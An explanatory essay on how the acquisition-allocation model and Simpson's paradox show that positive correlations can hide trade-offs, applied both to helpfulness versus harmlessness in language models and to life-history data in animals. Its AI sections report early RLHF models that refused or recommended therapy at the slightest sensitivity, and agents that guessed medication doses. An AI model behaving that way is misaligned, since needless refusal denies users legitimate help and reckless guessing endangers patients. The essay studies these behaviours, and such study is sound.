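# Why observational correlations can hide trade-offs between alignment objectives

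## What a trade-off is, and why a correlation is a different thing

A trade-off exists when getting more of one good thing means getting less of another. A household on a fixed budget faces one, because any money it adds to its housing budget must come from something else, such as cars. Yet families who spend more on housing often spend more on cars too, because some families have more money than others. The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong used this example in 1986 to explain why individual animals that put more into their offspring often also survived better, even though biologists had expected them to have less left for their own survival.

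Researchers who train AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar problem. They want a model to do what its users ask without causing harm, and there are good reasons to think these aims compete. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the two "often stand in opposition to each other". Across many models, though, the more helpful ones may well be the safer ones. That correlation would not show that the aims don't compete, just as finding that households with larger houses own more cars would not show that a household can spend the same money on both.

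### Helpfulness, harmlessness and their scores

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, and much of it relies on judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (a reward model or preference model) learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a second model. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during a training run.

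Here, helpfulness means how well a response or action does what the user asked. Harmlessness, which many researchers call safety, means how far the response or action avoids causing or aiding harm. Other definitions exist, and the differences matter. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets out a widely used version in which a helpful AI tries to answer all *non-harmful* questions, so helpfulness already includes some harmlessness.

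Neither helpfulness nor harmlessness has a natural unit, so researchers rely on evaluator scores. Each score comes from a particular judge, which may be a person, a preference model, or another language model working from written instructions. Bai and colleagues mostly let their paid crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and later found that researchers at their company agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

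Written instructions are more explicit, but they create a different problem, because their wording can make two scores correlate. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks in which a model acts as an agent, operating tools such as a medical record system. An evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and again on helpfulness. Plaut notes that the metrics are "in essence defined by the prompt given to the evaluator". The benchmark's original helpfulness prompt in effect had the evaluator judge whether the agent had completed the task *safely*. Plaut removed every reference to safety from that prompt, because it would have made the two scores rise and fall together whatever the agents did.

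### A trade-off is a causal claim

A claim that two objectives trade off is a causal claim that raising one lowers the other while certain stated things stay fixed. For example, if a family on a fixed income spends a thousand euros more on housing, it has a thousand euros less to spend on cars. If its income rises, it can spend more on both. So the claim "helpfulness trades off against harmlessness" is incomplete until we specify what stays fixed, whether that is the model, the training data, the training method or the set of requests.

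Causal claims of this sort are about interventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), one variable causes another if some ideal intervention on the first would change the value or probability of the second. An ideal intervention sets a variable so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, came close to this by training the same starting model on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data, or on both. The reward models trained on both frequently did worse than those trained on one kind of data. Even with this design, the results depended on the choice of score, because the harmlessness-trained models beat the helpfulness-trained ones on tests that penalise answers which only look helpful.

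Covariance and correlation are calculations on units as the investigator finds them. To compute the covariance, the investigator subtracts the average for each score from each unit's score, multiplies the unit's two differences, and averages the products over all units. The result is positive if units that are above average on one score tend to be above average on the other. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two scores' standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither calculation measures what would happen if somebody changed one of the scores, and quite different causal structures can produce exactly the same data.

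A negative correlation does not prove a trade-off either. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters* cites oaks, whose growth and reproduction correlate negatively because climate affects both, not because the trees divide their biomass between them. Work on language models sometimes infers a trade-off from a correlation anyway. *EvoPref* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for well-aligned models, treats a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness as confirmation that maximal helpfulness sometimes conflicts with safety. That may be true, but a search that discards solutions that are poor on both measures will tend to produce a negative correlation among the survivors, whether or not improving one quality would have damaged the other.

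### Limits of the task, the model and the training method

If there is a causal limit, something sets it, and it matters a good deal what that is.

Sometimes the task itself forces a trade-off. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, and another refuses and mentions the legal risks. The full answer is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful, and even a more capable model could not both supply the instructions and withhold them. However, this trade-off depends on how helpfulness is defined. If helpfulness covers only non-harmful questions, refusing does not reduce it and there is no conflict.

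Most requests allow an agent to be both helpful and safe. One of Plaut's tasks asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. An agent that entered a guess scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. A total refusal typically gets 0 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Plaut's summary of typical behaviour on the benchmark includes a strategy that earns full marks on both, which is to use the tools to find out what would be safe and then act. When an agent fails to find this strategy, the cause is something other than the task.

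The limit may then lie in the model. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. They also trained preference models on a mixture of both kinds of data, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models were better at judging both qualities at once and far less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture, so some of the conflict was due to the small size of some models.

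Or it may lie in the training method. Early in the same project, many of the trained models overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who voiced the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data collection. For the harmlessness data, they had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but contained almost no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and they proposed having crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

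On a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, the frontier is the set of attainable score pairs from which neither score can rise without the other falling. Inside the frontier, both scores can still improve. What is attainable depends on what stays fixed, so the frontier for one training method lies inside, or at best on, the frontier for the model, which in turn lies inside or on the frontier for the task. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) traces frontiers by training the same models repeatedly while varying the weight on each objective from 0.2 to 0.8. Its new method reaches better pairs of scores than the older methods do, so the older frontiers were limits of those methods.

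A model may stop improving in training without having reached the frontier. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its method converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small step in the model's parameters improves every objective at once. Being at such a point is necessary for being on the frontier but not sufficient, because a larger change in the parameters might still lead to a better pair of scores. Plaut's trained agents never found the strategies that were both safe and helpful, but Plaut leaves open whether the cause was DPO, a shortage of data or the objectives themselves.

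### Three comparisons that people use

Researchers who look for a trade-off without running an experiment usually compare models, checkpoints, or prompts and responses.

A comparison across models plots each model as a single point. Among the models that Plaut scored but had not trained, Llama 3.2 3B got 1.39 for helpfulness and 1.23 for safety, while Qwen 3 14B in its "thinking" mode got 2.73 and 1.80. The larger model scored higher on both, but the two models differ in size, training data, developer and post-training, and any of these differences could have raised both scores.

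Comparing checkpoints removes many of those differences, because all the points come from one run. Bai and colleagues periodically scored a 52-billion-parameter model during training, on helpfulness prompts and on prompts written to provoke harm. Its harmlessness score ended up near the top of the range in their comparison data, while its helpfulness score stayed within the ordinary range. From this they recognised that they had pushed harmlessness too far. But checkpoints still differ in how much training the model has had, and more training can improve a model in every respect.

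At the finest level, that of individual prompts and responses, Plaut found almost no linear relation between helpfulness and safety across the agents' attempts in the training data (R², the square of the correlation, was 0.01). Plaut adds that this does not imply the two are independent. Given their typical scores, refusals and reckless successes lower the correlation, while careful successes and failed reckless attempts raise it. These effects can cancel, leaving a correlation near zero.

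There is no reason to expect the three comparisons to agree. For example, psychologists have known for decades that people who are faster at mental tests are generally also more accurate, even though any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes this case.

### How falling trends add up to a rising one

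The law of total covariance gives the exact relation between what happens inside groups and what happens in the pooled data. For two scores A and B, and a variable G that sorts the units into groups,

cov(A, B) = E[cov(A, B | G)] + cov(E[A | G], E[B | G]).

Here E means an average, and the bar means "within a given group". The first term on the right is the average covariance within the groups, and the second is the covariance between the groups' averages.

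Suppose a researcher trains three variants from each of two source models, varying the weight given to harmlessness. The scores in this example are invented.

| Source model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 3 |
| Weak | 2 | 2 |
| Weak | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | 5 | 7 |
| Strong | 6 | 6 |
| Strong | 7 | 5 |

Among the weak model's variants, harmlessness falls by one point for each point gained in helpfulness. The correlation is −1 and the covariance is (−1 + 0 − 1)/3, or about −0.67. The strong model's variants give the same figures. The weak model's variants average 2 on both scores, and the strong model's average 6. Both averages are two points from the overall average of 4, so the between-group covariance is 2 × 2 = 4. The total covariance is 4 − 0.67 = 3.33, which gives a correlation of about +0.71. Someone who saw the six points without the first column would report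 that helpfulness and harmlessness rise together.

The sign of the pooled correlation depends on how far apart the source models are, even if the trade-off within each model stays the same. If the strong model were only one point better on each score, the between-group term would shrink to 0.25 and the total would be −0.42, so the trade-off would be visible in the pooled data. The total becomes positive once the gap exceeds about 1.6 points.

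This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups makes an association appear, disappear or reverse. It requires a grouping variable related to both of the other variables, which here is the strength of the source model. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. That figure may understate the risk for language models, because they differ enormously in general ability, and random tables have no such strong common cause built into them.

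The within-group figure is not always the right one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deciding whether to split the data requires causal knowledge that the data cannot supply. One should divide by a common cause of the two variables, but not by something that lies on the path from one to the other. Dividing by source model passes this test, since post-training cannot change which model it started from. Even then, if the variants had come from different laboratories rather than from one researcher's deliberate settings, some might have had better data or longer training than others, which could hide the trade-off within each group as well. Household incomes also vary by degrees rather than falling into two classes, and van Noordwijk and de Jong's model gives the covariance for that case, based on how much the totals and the shares each vary.

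## The acquisition-allocation model, step by step

Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology about how organisms divide their effort between growing, reproducing and staying alive. It predicts that reproduction costs survival, because an animal cannot spend the same energy on both its young and its own upkeep. Biologists had good reason to trust this prediction. Without trade-offs, natural selection would maximise every useful trait at once, producing impossible "darwinian demons" (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs*).

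The song sparrows of Mandarte Island in Canada did not show the expected trade-off between raising young and surviving. *The Cost of Reproduction in Birds* (Nur, 1988) re-examined figures that Smith published in 1981. Females that survived to the following year had raised an average of 5.62 nestlings during the season, compared with 4.69 for those that did not survive. The survivors had also laid more eggs (8.52 against 7.62), though that difference was not statistically significant. Survival was highest among females that laid seven to nine eggs and lower among those that laid fewer or more. Faced with mixed results like these, several researchers suggested in the early 1980s that any cost of reproduction may have had little influence on how birds breed.

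Van Noordwijk and de Jong showed in 1986 that two traits can be positively correlated across birds even if, for every bird, putting more resources into one leaves less for the other.

### Totals and shares

Let A be the total amount of resource that an individual acquires, in kilojoules or any other unit, and let B be the share of it that goes to reproduction, a number between 0 and 1. (A and B no longer stand for two scores, as they did in the law of total covariance above.) Whatever does not go to reproduction goes to survival. The two traits are then

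R = AB and S = A(1 − B).

Biologists often call this the Y-model, because one stem splits into two arms. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* (Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues, 2013) compares it to a fork, with acquisition as the handle and allocation as the tines.

R and S add up to A for every individual in the examples that follow, so the trade-off is exact. If a bird with 10 units raises the share it allocates to reproduction from 0.5 to 0.6, reproduction goes from 5 units to 6 and survival goes from 5 to 4.

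Across individuals, the total A has average a and variance Va, and the share B has average b and variance Vb. The model assumes that A and B are independent, so knowing how much an individual has does not help predict how it divides that amount. Real animals may violate this assumption. *Genetic and phenotypic variation in resource acquisition and allocation* (King, 2010) found that crickets did, although the model's predictions still held up well for them.

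R and S are amounts of resource, but field biologists count nestlings and surviving adults. If every unit of resource produces the same number of nestlings, converting resource to nestlings changes the size of the covariance but not its sign, and the correlation stays the same.

### Deriving the covariance

The covariance of R and S equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Their product is A²B(1 − B). Because A and B are independent, the average of this product is the average of A² multiplied by the average of B(1 − B).

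A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the average of A² is a² + Va. In the same way the average of B² is b² + Vb, which makes the average of B(1 − B) equal to b − b² − Vb, or b(1 − b) − Vb. The averages of R and S themselves are ab and a(1 − b). Putting these together,

cov(R, S) = (a² + Va)(b(1 − b) − Vb) − a²b(1 − b).

After multiplying out, the two terms in a²b(1 − b) cancel, which leaves

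cov(R, S) = b(1 − b)Va − a²Vb − VaVb.

The law of total covariance gives the same result and makes the terms easier to interpret. We first group individuals by their total. Within a group, any increase in one trait means an equal decrease in the other, so the covariance is −A²Vb. Its average over all the groups is −(a² + Va)Vb, which is the trade-off's contribution. Between groups, the average of R is Ab and the average of S is A(1 − b). Both rise with A, and their covariance is b(1 − b)Va, which is the contribution of unequal acquisition. The totals correspond to the weak and strong source models in the earlier table.

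The covariance is negative when the trade-off's contribution is the larger one. Dividing both contributions by b(1 − b) and by a² + Va turns this into the condition

Vb / [b(1 − b)] > Va / (a² + Va).

Each side is a pure number between 0 and 1. The left side is the variance of the share divided by the largest variance that a share with that average could have, which occurs when some individuals put everything into reproduction and the rest put in nothing. The right side is the variance of the total divided by the average of its square.

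Summaries of the model are often looser than this. Bliard and colleagues, for instance, write that the trade-off does not show among individuals when the variance in acquisition is greater than the variance in allocation. That works as a rule of thumb, but it cannot be literally correct, because the share allocated has no unit and so its variance can't be compared directly with that of acquisition, which does. Measuring food in joules instead of kilojoules would multiply Va by a million without changing the animals.

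### Two islands with the same trade-off

This example uses invented numbers to compare birds on two islands. On the patchy island, some territories have far more food than others, but the birds all divide their food in much the same way. On the uniform island, the territories are more alike, and the birds differ more in how they divide their food.

| | Patchy island | Uniform island |
|---|---|---|
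| Average total, a | 10 | 10 |
| Average share, b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of total, Va | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of share, Vb | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Covariance of R and S | +0.74 | −0.76 |
| Correlation of R and S | +0.59 | −0.60 |

For the patchy island, the formula gives 0.25 × 4 − 100 × 0.0025 − 4 × 0.0025, which is 1 − 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.74. For the uniform island, it gives 0.25 − 1 − 0.01 = −0.76. The variance of R is a²Vb + b²Va + VaVb, and the variance of S is the same because the average share is one half. Both variances equal 1.26 on each island, so the correlations are 0.74/1.26 and −0.76/1.26.

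Reproduction therefore has the same average and variance on both islands, and so does survival. On the uniform island, Va is a hundred times as large as Vb, but the correlation is still negative, contrary to the rule of thumb.

The reversal is easier to follow with individual birds, so the next table compares one whose total and share are both one standard deviation above average with one whose total and share are both one standard deviation below average.

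| Island | Total | Share to reproduction | Reproduction, R | Survival, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 12 | 0.55 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Patchy | 8 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Uniform | 11 | 0.60 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Uniform | 9 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The richer bird on the patchy island puts a larger share into reproduction than the poorer one and still has more left for survival. Reproduction still reduces what it has for survival. If it cut its reproductive share to 0.45, it would have 6.6 units for survival instead of 5.4. On the uniform island, the richer bird's advantage is too small to make up for its larger share, so it has less left for survival than the poorer bird.

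### The four corollaries

Van Noordwijk and de Jong drew four corollaries from the model, each describing what happens when one quantity changes and the others stay constant.

If only the total varies, Vb is zero and the covariance is b(1 − b)Va, which cannot be negative. Because all individuals divide their totals in the same proportion, they lie on a rising straight line on a plot of S against R, the correlation is +1, and the trade-off does not appear in the data.

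If instead only the share varies, the covariance is −a²Vb, the points lie on the falling line R + S = a, and the correlation is −1. Anyone who expects a trade-off to appear as a negative correlation is in effect assuming something close to this case.

The trade-off is easier to see when the average share is far from one half. The factor b(1 − b) peaks at 0.25 when the average share is 0.5 and drops to 0.09 when it is 0.9. On the patchy island, moving the average share from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the covariance from +0.74 to +0.10, and beyond about 0.93 the covariance would turn negative. If survival receives only a tenth of any extra food, having more food does little to improve survival, but a shift of five percentage points in the share still moves as much food as before. Worley, Houle and Barrett (2003), in *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits*,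 reach a similar result for organisms that divide their resources in two stages. They find that a negative covariance is more likely when the share that separates two traits is closer to 0 or 1 than to 0.5.

Worley and colleagues, however, kept the variance of the share constant while its average changed, which they expect to be about right only when the share stays away from 0 and 1. A share that averages 0.95 has little room to vary. If Vb shrinks in proportion to b(1 − b), the left side of the sign condition does not change, so lopsidedness does not affect the sign.

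A higher average total also helps expose the trade-off, because a²Vb grows with a and the contribution of unequal acquisition does not. If every bird on the patchy island found 10 more units of food, the covariance would fall from +0.74 to −0.01, and with another 10 units each it would fall to −1.26. But this depends on all the birds gaining the same amount. Extra food that goes mostly to the birds that already had the most may not expose the trade-off. For example, if every bird's total doubled, Va would quadruple along with a², and the correlation would stay at +0.59.

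Observations of well-fed animals do not obviously support this corollary. Bliard and colleagues cite several species in which captive animals with unlimited food showed no trade-off, and they expect trade-offs to show more readily in harsh conditions. This could be consistent with the formula if unlimited food removes the constraint altogether. The model assumes that a unit allocated to one trait is unavailable to the other, but an animal that can eat more need not face that choice.

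### Why acquisition often varies more

The formula allows a positive or negative correlation, but there are reasons to expect variation in acquisition to dominate fairly often and make the correlation positive. Worley and colleagues give a genetic reason, drawn from earlier work by Charlesworth and by Houle. Many traits affect how well an organism gathers resources, so more genes probably influence its total than influence how it splits resources between any particular pair of traits. Genetic variation in acquisition may therefore exceed genetic variation in allocation.

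Nur reached a similar conclusion by modeling how many eggs a bird should lay. Females in the model differ in condition, which covers anything that affects their own chance of survival, from territory to health. Each additional egg lowers a female's survival, whatever her condition, and each female lays the number of eggs that gives her the most surviving offspring over her lifetime. Females in better condition should lay more eggs, but not so many that their survival drops below that of females in poorer condition. The birds with the largest clutches therefore survive best, even though each egg lowers their chance of survival. This result held for all nine combinations of curves Nur tried for how clutch size affects offspring and survival.

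The positive correlation between egg number and survival depends on good conditions also helping the mother survive. If they help only the chicks, the females in the best conditions lay the most eggs and survive worst, so the trade-off is visible. The effect on the mother can be small. In one of Nur's examples, good conditions raise offspring survival by 80%, and a 6% difference in adult survival can be enough to make the correlation positive.

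### What the sign of a correlation reveals

If a trade-off exists and the model's assumptions hold, the sign of the correlation shows whether individuals differ more, in relative terms, in what they acquire or in how they allocate it. Beckerman and colleagues apply this idea to insects and their relatives, which use chitin in their outer shells to help protect against predators and in their gut linings to help protect against parasites. A positive genetic correlation between the two defences would suggest that most of the genetic variation lies in the signals that start chitin production for both, while a negative one would suggest that most of it lies after the point where the pathway divides.

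The sign of the correlation can also change within a single population. Nur reanalysed records of pied flycatchers in the Forest of Dean in England from 1950 to 1962, comparing females that reared seven to nine young with females that reared five or six. The females with large broods survived better in six years, worse in six and equally well in one. Among first-time breeders they survived worse in eight of the thirteen years, but among the most experienced breeders they did so in only one year of six. Nur suggests that experienced females tend to have a large brood only when conditions are good, whereas beginners often attempt one in average or poor conditions, which makes the cost to survival visible. This fits the model well, but Nur mentions other possible explanations, including that the cost itself varied from year to year and that females prone to large broods died before they could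 gain experience.

The sign of the correlation doesn't show whether a trade-off exists. The model assumes a trade-off and derives the correlations that can follow, but a world with no trade-off can produce the same ones. Suppose that birds differ in some general quality with an average of 5 and a variance of 0.74, and that R and S each equal this quality plus a separate element of luck with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.52. Both traits then have an average of 5, a variance of 1.26 and a covariance of 0.74, exactly as on the patchy island, even though a bird in this population would lose nothing by raising more young.

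Recent work still faces this difficulty. In *Early-life reproductive success predicts lifespan*, Cattelan and Valenzano (2026) took sperm from male turquoise killifish at three ages, used it to fertilise eggs, and counted the embryos still alive after 72 hours. At nine weeks, a rise in embryo survival from 25% to 75% was associated with a lifespan about 17% longer, while embryo survival at the two later ages did not predict lifespan. Cattelan and Valenzano conclude that reproduction and lifespan "do not trade off" in these fish. In support, they simulated fish whose intrinsic quality raises both reproductive success and lifespan, and the simulation reproduced the pattern. Differences in quality are therefore enough to explain the pattern, but this does not rule out a trade-off. If fish differ enough in their total resources, reproduction and lifespan would be positively correlated even if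 reproducing shortened each fish's life. Cattelan and Valenzano accept that other hidden differences between individuals could account for the data. They also suggest manipulating reproductive effort, though mainly to find out where the differences in quality come from.

Nur says that a positive correlation doesn't show whether a cost exists, and that only a manipulation could. Nur argues that a negative correlation is evidence for a cost, because birds that adjust their clutches to their condition can turn a negative correlation positive but can't turn a positive one negative. The argument is sound for that source of confusion, but there are others, such as pooling data from different years. Among great tits on the Dutch island of Vlieland, 60% of the parents that reared 11 or 12 young in a year were still there the following winter, compared with 24% of those that reared 17 to 21. These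 figures pool many years, and Nur notes that more adults may also have died in years with many nestlings, for example because they faced more competition for food. The correlation could then be negative even if no parent had shortened its own life by rearing more young.

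## Where the simple model fails, and how it has fared in tests

The formula for the covariance of reproduction and survival assumes that an individual's total resources are independent of how it divides them, that it divides them only once, and that every unit of resource adds the same amount to a trait. Real organisms often violate these assumptions, and violating any of them can change the sign of the correlation.

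### When richer individuals divide their resources differently

A hungry animal may divide its food differently from a well-fed one, and theory allows for a shift in either direction. *Effects of Nutritional Status During Sexual Maturation and Resource Availability* describes two strategies for animals that can breed more than once. Under terminal investment, an animal puts more into its current brood as its prospects of breeding again get worse. Under reproductive restraint, it puts less into the current brood and keeps more for later ones. King adds that the ability to gather food itself requires resources, so the way an animal divides its resources also affects how much it acquires.

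In *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021) call the independence assumption too restrictive for the variety of strategies across species, citing a 2016 study by Descamps and colleagues. The sand crickets that King studied, which divide energy between flight muscles and ovaries, show how large the dependence can be. King's figures imply that crickets on the smallest ration put about 78% of this energy into flight muscles, compared with about 54% for crickets with unlimited food. Across all the crickets, the correlation between the total energy for flight muscles and ovaries and the share for flight muscles was −0.46.

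Let C be the covariance of the total A and the share B. If A and B follow a joint normal distribution, the formula becomes

cov(R, S) = b(1 − b)Va − a²Vb − VaVb + a(1 − 2b)C − C².

The last two terms are new. If the average share is one half, the first is zero and C² is usually tiny, so dependence has little effect. Otherwise, its effect depends on which trait the richer individuals favour. Suppose the birds on the patchy island put an average of 80% of their food into reproduction. With independence, the covariance is +0.38. If the total and the share have a correlation of +0.5, the covariance falls to +0.08, because richer birds put a larger share into reproduction and little of their extra food goes to survival. If the correlation is −0.5, the covariance rises to +0.68.

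At a correlation of +0.7, the covariance drops just below zero. The variances of the total and the share have not changed, so the sign no longer shows which of them varies more.

In King's crickets, flight takes more than half of the energy, and crickets with more energy put a larger share of it into their ovaries. This dependence between energy and allocation should raise the covariance. For all the crickets together, the original formula gives about −0.51 and the extended one about −0.35. The correction is sizeable but rough, because the shares are not exactly normally distributed, and the result is still negative.

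### Allocation in stages

Many organisms divide their resources more than once. A plant may first divide them between growth and reproduction, then divide the reproductive share between pollen and seeds. Pollen and seeds compete for that share, but its size can vary among plants even if they all have the same total resources. Worley and colleagues show that differences at the early split can hide the later trade-off, just as differences in acquisition do.

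For example, suppose every plant in a population has 10 units. The share that goes to reproduction averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The share of the reproductive budget that goes to pollen also averages 0.5, but with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table compares a plant one standard deviation above average on both shares with a plant one standard deviation below average on both.

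| Share to reproduction | Share of that to pollen | Growth | Pollen | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The first plant has more pollen and more seeds but less growth. Across the population, the reproductive budget has an average of 5 and a variance of 1, so the original formula gives pollen and seeds a covariance of 0.25 − 0.0625 − 0.0025 = 0.185. Their correlation is +0.59, as on the patchy island, while growth has a correlation of −0.89 with each of them. A biologist who measured each plant's total would find no variation, and might wrongly conclude that a trade-off between pollen and seeds couldn't be hidden.

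Real plants may well behave like this. According to Worley and colleagues, comparisons between the sexes in plant species with distinct sexual forms support a trade-off between male and female function. But biologists have rarely found the negative genetic correlation that such a trade-off should produce within populations of hermaphrodites.

### Genetic correlations

A genetic correlation compares the inherited parts of two traits, which biologists estimate from the resemblance between relatives. The problem of unequal acquisition remains, because genes affect how well an animal finds and digests food, and relatives share those genes. A genetic correlation leaves out only the differences in acquisition that aren't inherited, such as the luck of finding a good territory. The same formula applies, with genetic variances in place of the total variances.

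Houle's 1991 argument about the number of genes, mentioned earlier, applies here. Suppose that thirty genes affect the total, ten affect the share, and each gene contributes the same amount of relative variation. The genetic correlation would be positive, even though each of the ten allocation genes benefits one trait only at the other's expense.

Allocation genes also interact with acquisition genes, a complication that Worley and colleagues trace to 1992 work by de Jong and van Noordwijk. Because the share is multiplied by the total, a gene that changes the share by five percentage points shifts 0.6 units of food in a bird that has 12 units, but only 0.4 in a bird that has 8.

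Biologists study genetic correlations partly to predict evolution. When two traits have a positive genetic correlation, selection for one tends to raise the other. Worley and colleagues simulated evolution in organisms that divide their resources in two stages, giving the early split a tenth of the variance of the later one, the same variance, or ten times as much. When the early split varied more, the competing traits could at first evolve in the opposite direction from the one their trade-off predicts. A positive genetic correlation may therefore correctly predict the next few generations but poorly predict what the population can eventually achieve.

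### Curved returns and free improvements

The simple model also assumes that the tenth unit of food does as much good as the first. It often does less, since a nest can hold only so many chicks. Four birds from the patchy island are enough to show the effect. Two have 12 units of food and two have 8. In each pair, one bird puts 55% of its food into reproduction and the other puts in 45%. Across the four birds, the correlation between reproduction and survival is +0.59, the same as for the whole island.

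Now suppose that neither trait benefits from more than 4.4 units. Both rich birds reach this ceiling on both traits, so they face no trade-off. The two poor birds still do, because each reaches the ceiling on one trait and gets only 3.6 units of the other. The correlation across the four birds becomes −0.33, because the ceiling limits what the rich birds can gain and so reveals the trade-off among the poor ones.

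Individuals may also differ in how much they get out of each unit of a resource. Richardson and Smiseth (2018), in *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages*, cite the water flea *Daphnia pulicaria*, in which traits remain positively correlated even after researchers control for how much each animal acquires. The water fleas differ in how efficiently they use their food, and a more efficient animal can do better on both traits.

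Animal breeders have produced such improvements on purpose. In many experiments, they selected animals that ate less for the same amount of meat, milk or eggs. Douhard and colleagues found that these animals generally spent less energy on maintaining their bodies. The allocation model predicts poorer survival or later reproduction as a result, but the animals generally showed neither. Maintenance takes from about 10% of the energy in pigs and poultry to more than 50% in ruminants such as cattle, so the potential energy savings are large. The original animals were inside the frontier, so breeders could improve one trait without making the other worse.

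### Tests on scorpions, crickets and beetles

Brown (2003), in *Offspring Size-Number Trade-Offs in Scorpions*, tested the model with 30 datasets from 10 species, some covering several populations or years. A mother with a given amount to invest can have many small offspring or a few large ones. Under the model, the correlation between offspring size and number should be more negative in datasets where mothers vary a lot in how they divide their investment, compared with how much they vary in total investment. Brown found this pattern across all the data and within a single species, *Centruroides vittatus*. It held for different measures of offspring size and after adjusting for the mothers' size.

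King has two criticisms of this kind of test. First, the ratio of the two variances is enough to predict the correlation only if the averages stay the same, and a larger average usually comes with a larger variance. Second, Brown estimated both acquisition and allocation from clutch mass, as did Christians in a 2000 study of waterfowl that also supported the model. This second problem is more serious than King suggests. Clutch mass is roughly the number of offspring multiplied by their average size, so if it barely varies, larger offspring must come in smaller clutches, even if nothing limits how much mothers can invest.

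King's own experiment controlled food directly. King gave newly adult female crickets unlimited food, a ration chosen to halve the mass of their ovaries, or just over what they needed to survive for 20 days. After seven days, King weighed their flight muscles and ovaries, leaving out females whose flight muscles had completely broken down. To reduce variation in allocation, King also ran a separate analysis of the 2,481 crickets, out of 4,148, whose flight muscles had not begun to break down. The table gives the correlations between flight muscle and ovary mass.

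| Food | All 4,148 crickets | Intact flight muscles only |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ration | −0.63 | −0.02 |
| Middle ration | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Unlimited | −0.57 | −0.03 |
| All three together | −0.31 | +0.31 |

Pooling the rations makes acquisition more variable, which raises the correlation in both columns. Restricting the analysis to crickets with intact muscles makes allocation less variable, which also raises the correlation. Together, the two changes make it positive. King, Roff and Fairbairn (2011), in *Trade-off acquisition and allocation in Gryllus firmus*, describe the results as strong support for the model, and these comparisons justify that description. But separating the crickets by food did not always reveal the trade-off. Among those with intact muscles, the correlation was close to zero on two of the three diets, probably because so little variation in allocation remained.

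Richardson and Smiseth controlled acquisition at three points in the lives of 187 female burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcasses of small animals. Each female had either a lot or little to eat as a larva, and either a lot or little as an adult before breeding. She then received either a large mouse carcass (23–28 g) or a small one (3–8 g) to breed on. Richardson and Smiseth expected three pairs of traits to be positively correlated when they ignored these differences in acquisition, and negatively correlated when they took them into account.

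Only one pair, the number and size of larvae, came close. The two showed no clear relationship overall, but they were negatively related among females with small carcasses. Richardson and Smiseth conclude that variation in carcass size had masked the trade-off. That explains part of the result, but females with large carcasses showed no trade-off even when analysed separately. In 90 of their 106 broods, the larvae left before finishing the carcass, so food was no longer scarce for them, much like the rich birds that had reached the ceiling. The other two pairs, egg number with egg size and brood mass with the mother's lifespan, were unrelated in every analysis.

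A test on male Australian field crickets went against the model. In *How resource acquisition influences the detection of trade-offs* (2025), researchers fed males a continuous range of diets, then resampled them to create populations with different distributions of acquisition. They found trade-offs, most clearly between immune function and traits that matter after mating, but the distribution of acquisition had no systematic effect on how strong the trade-offs looked. They suggest that allocation in several stages may explain why trade-offs are so hard to detect. However, adding stages does not by itself cancel the effect of acquisition. If shares don't depend on the total, more variation in the total still pushes up the covariance between any two traits. Their explanation would work if the males varied so much at the early stages of allocation that differences in diet added little, or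 if diet also changed how the males divided their resources.

### Whether the model could ever be wrong

The model can produce a correlation of either sign, so no correlation alone could contradict it. That makes it easy to use as an excuse when an expected trade-off doesn't appear. Biologists often cite it in such cases, but King and Brown both note that researchers have rarely tested it.

Glazier argued in 1999 that negative correlations should be more common in laboratory animals than in wild ones, because laboratory animals have more uniform access to food. A review of published studies supported this. But King notes that other biologists have claimed that acquisition varies least where food is scarce, which would make negative correlations more common in the wild. Since nobody had measured acquisition, either result could have counted in the model's favour.

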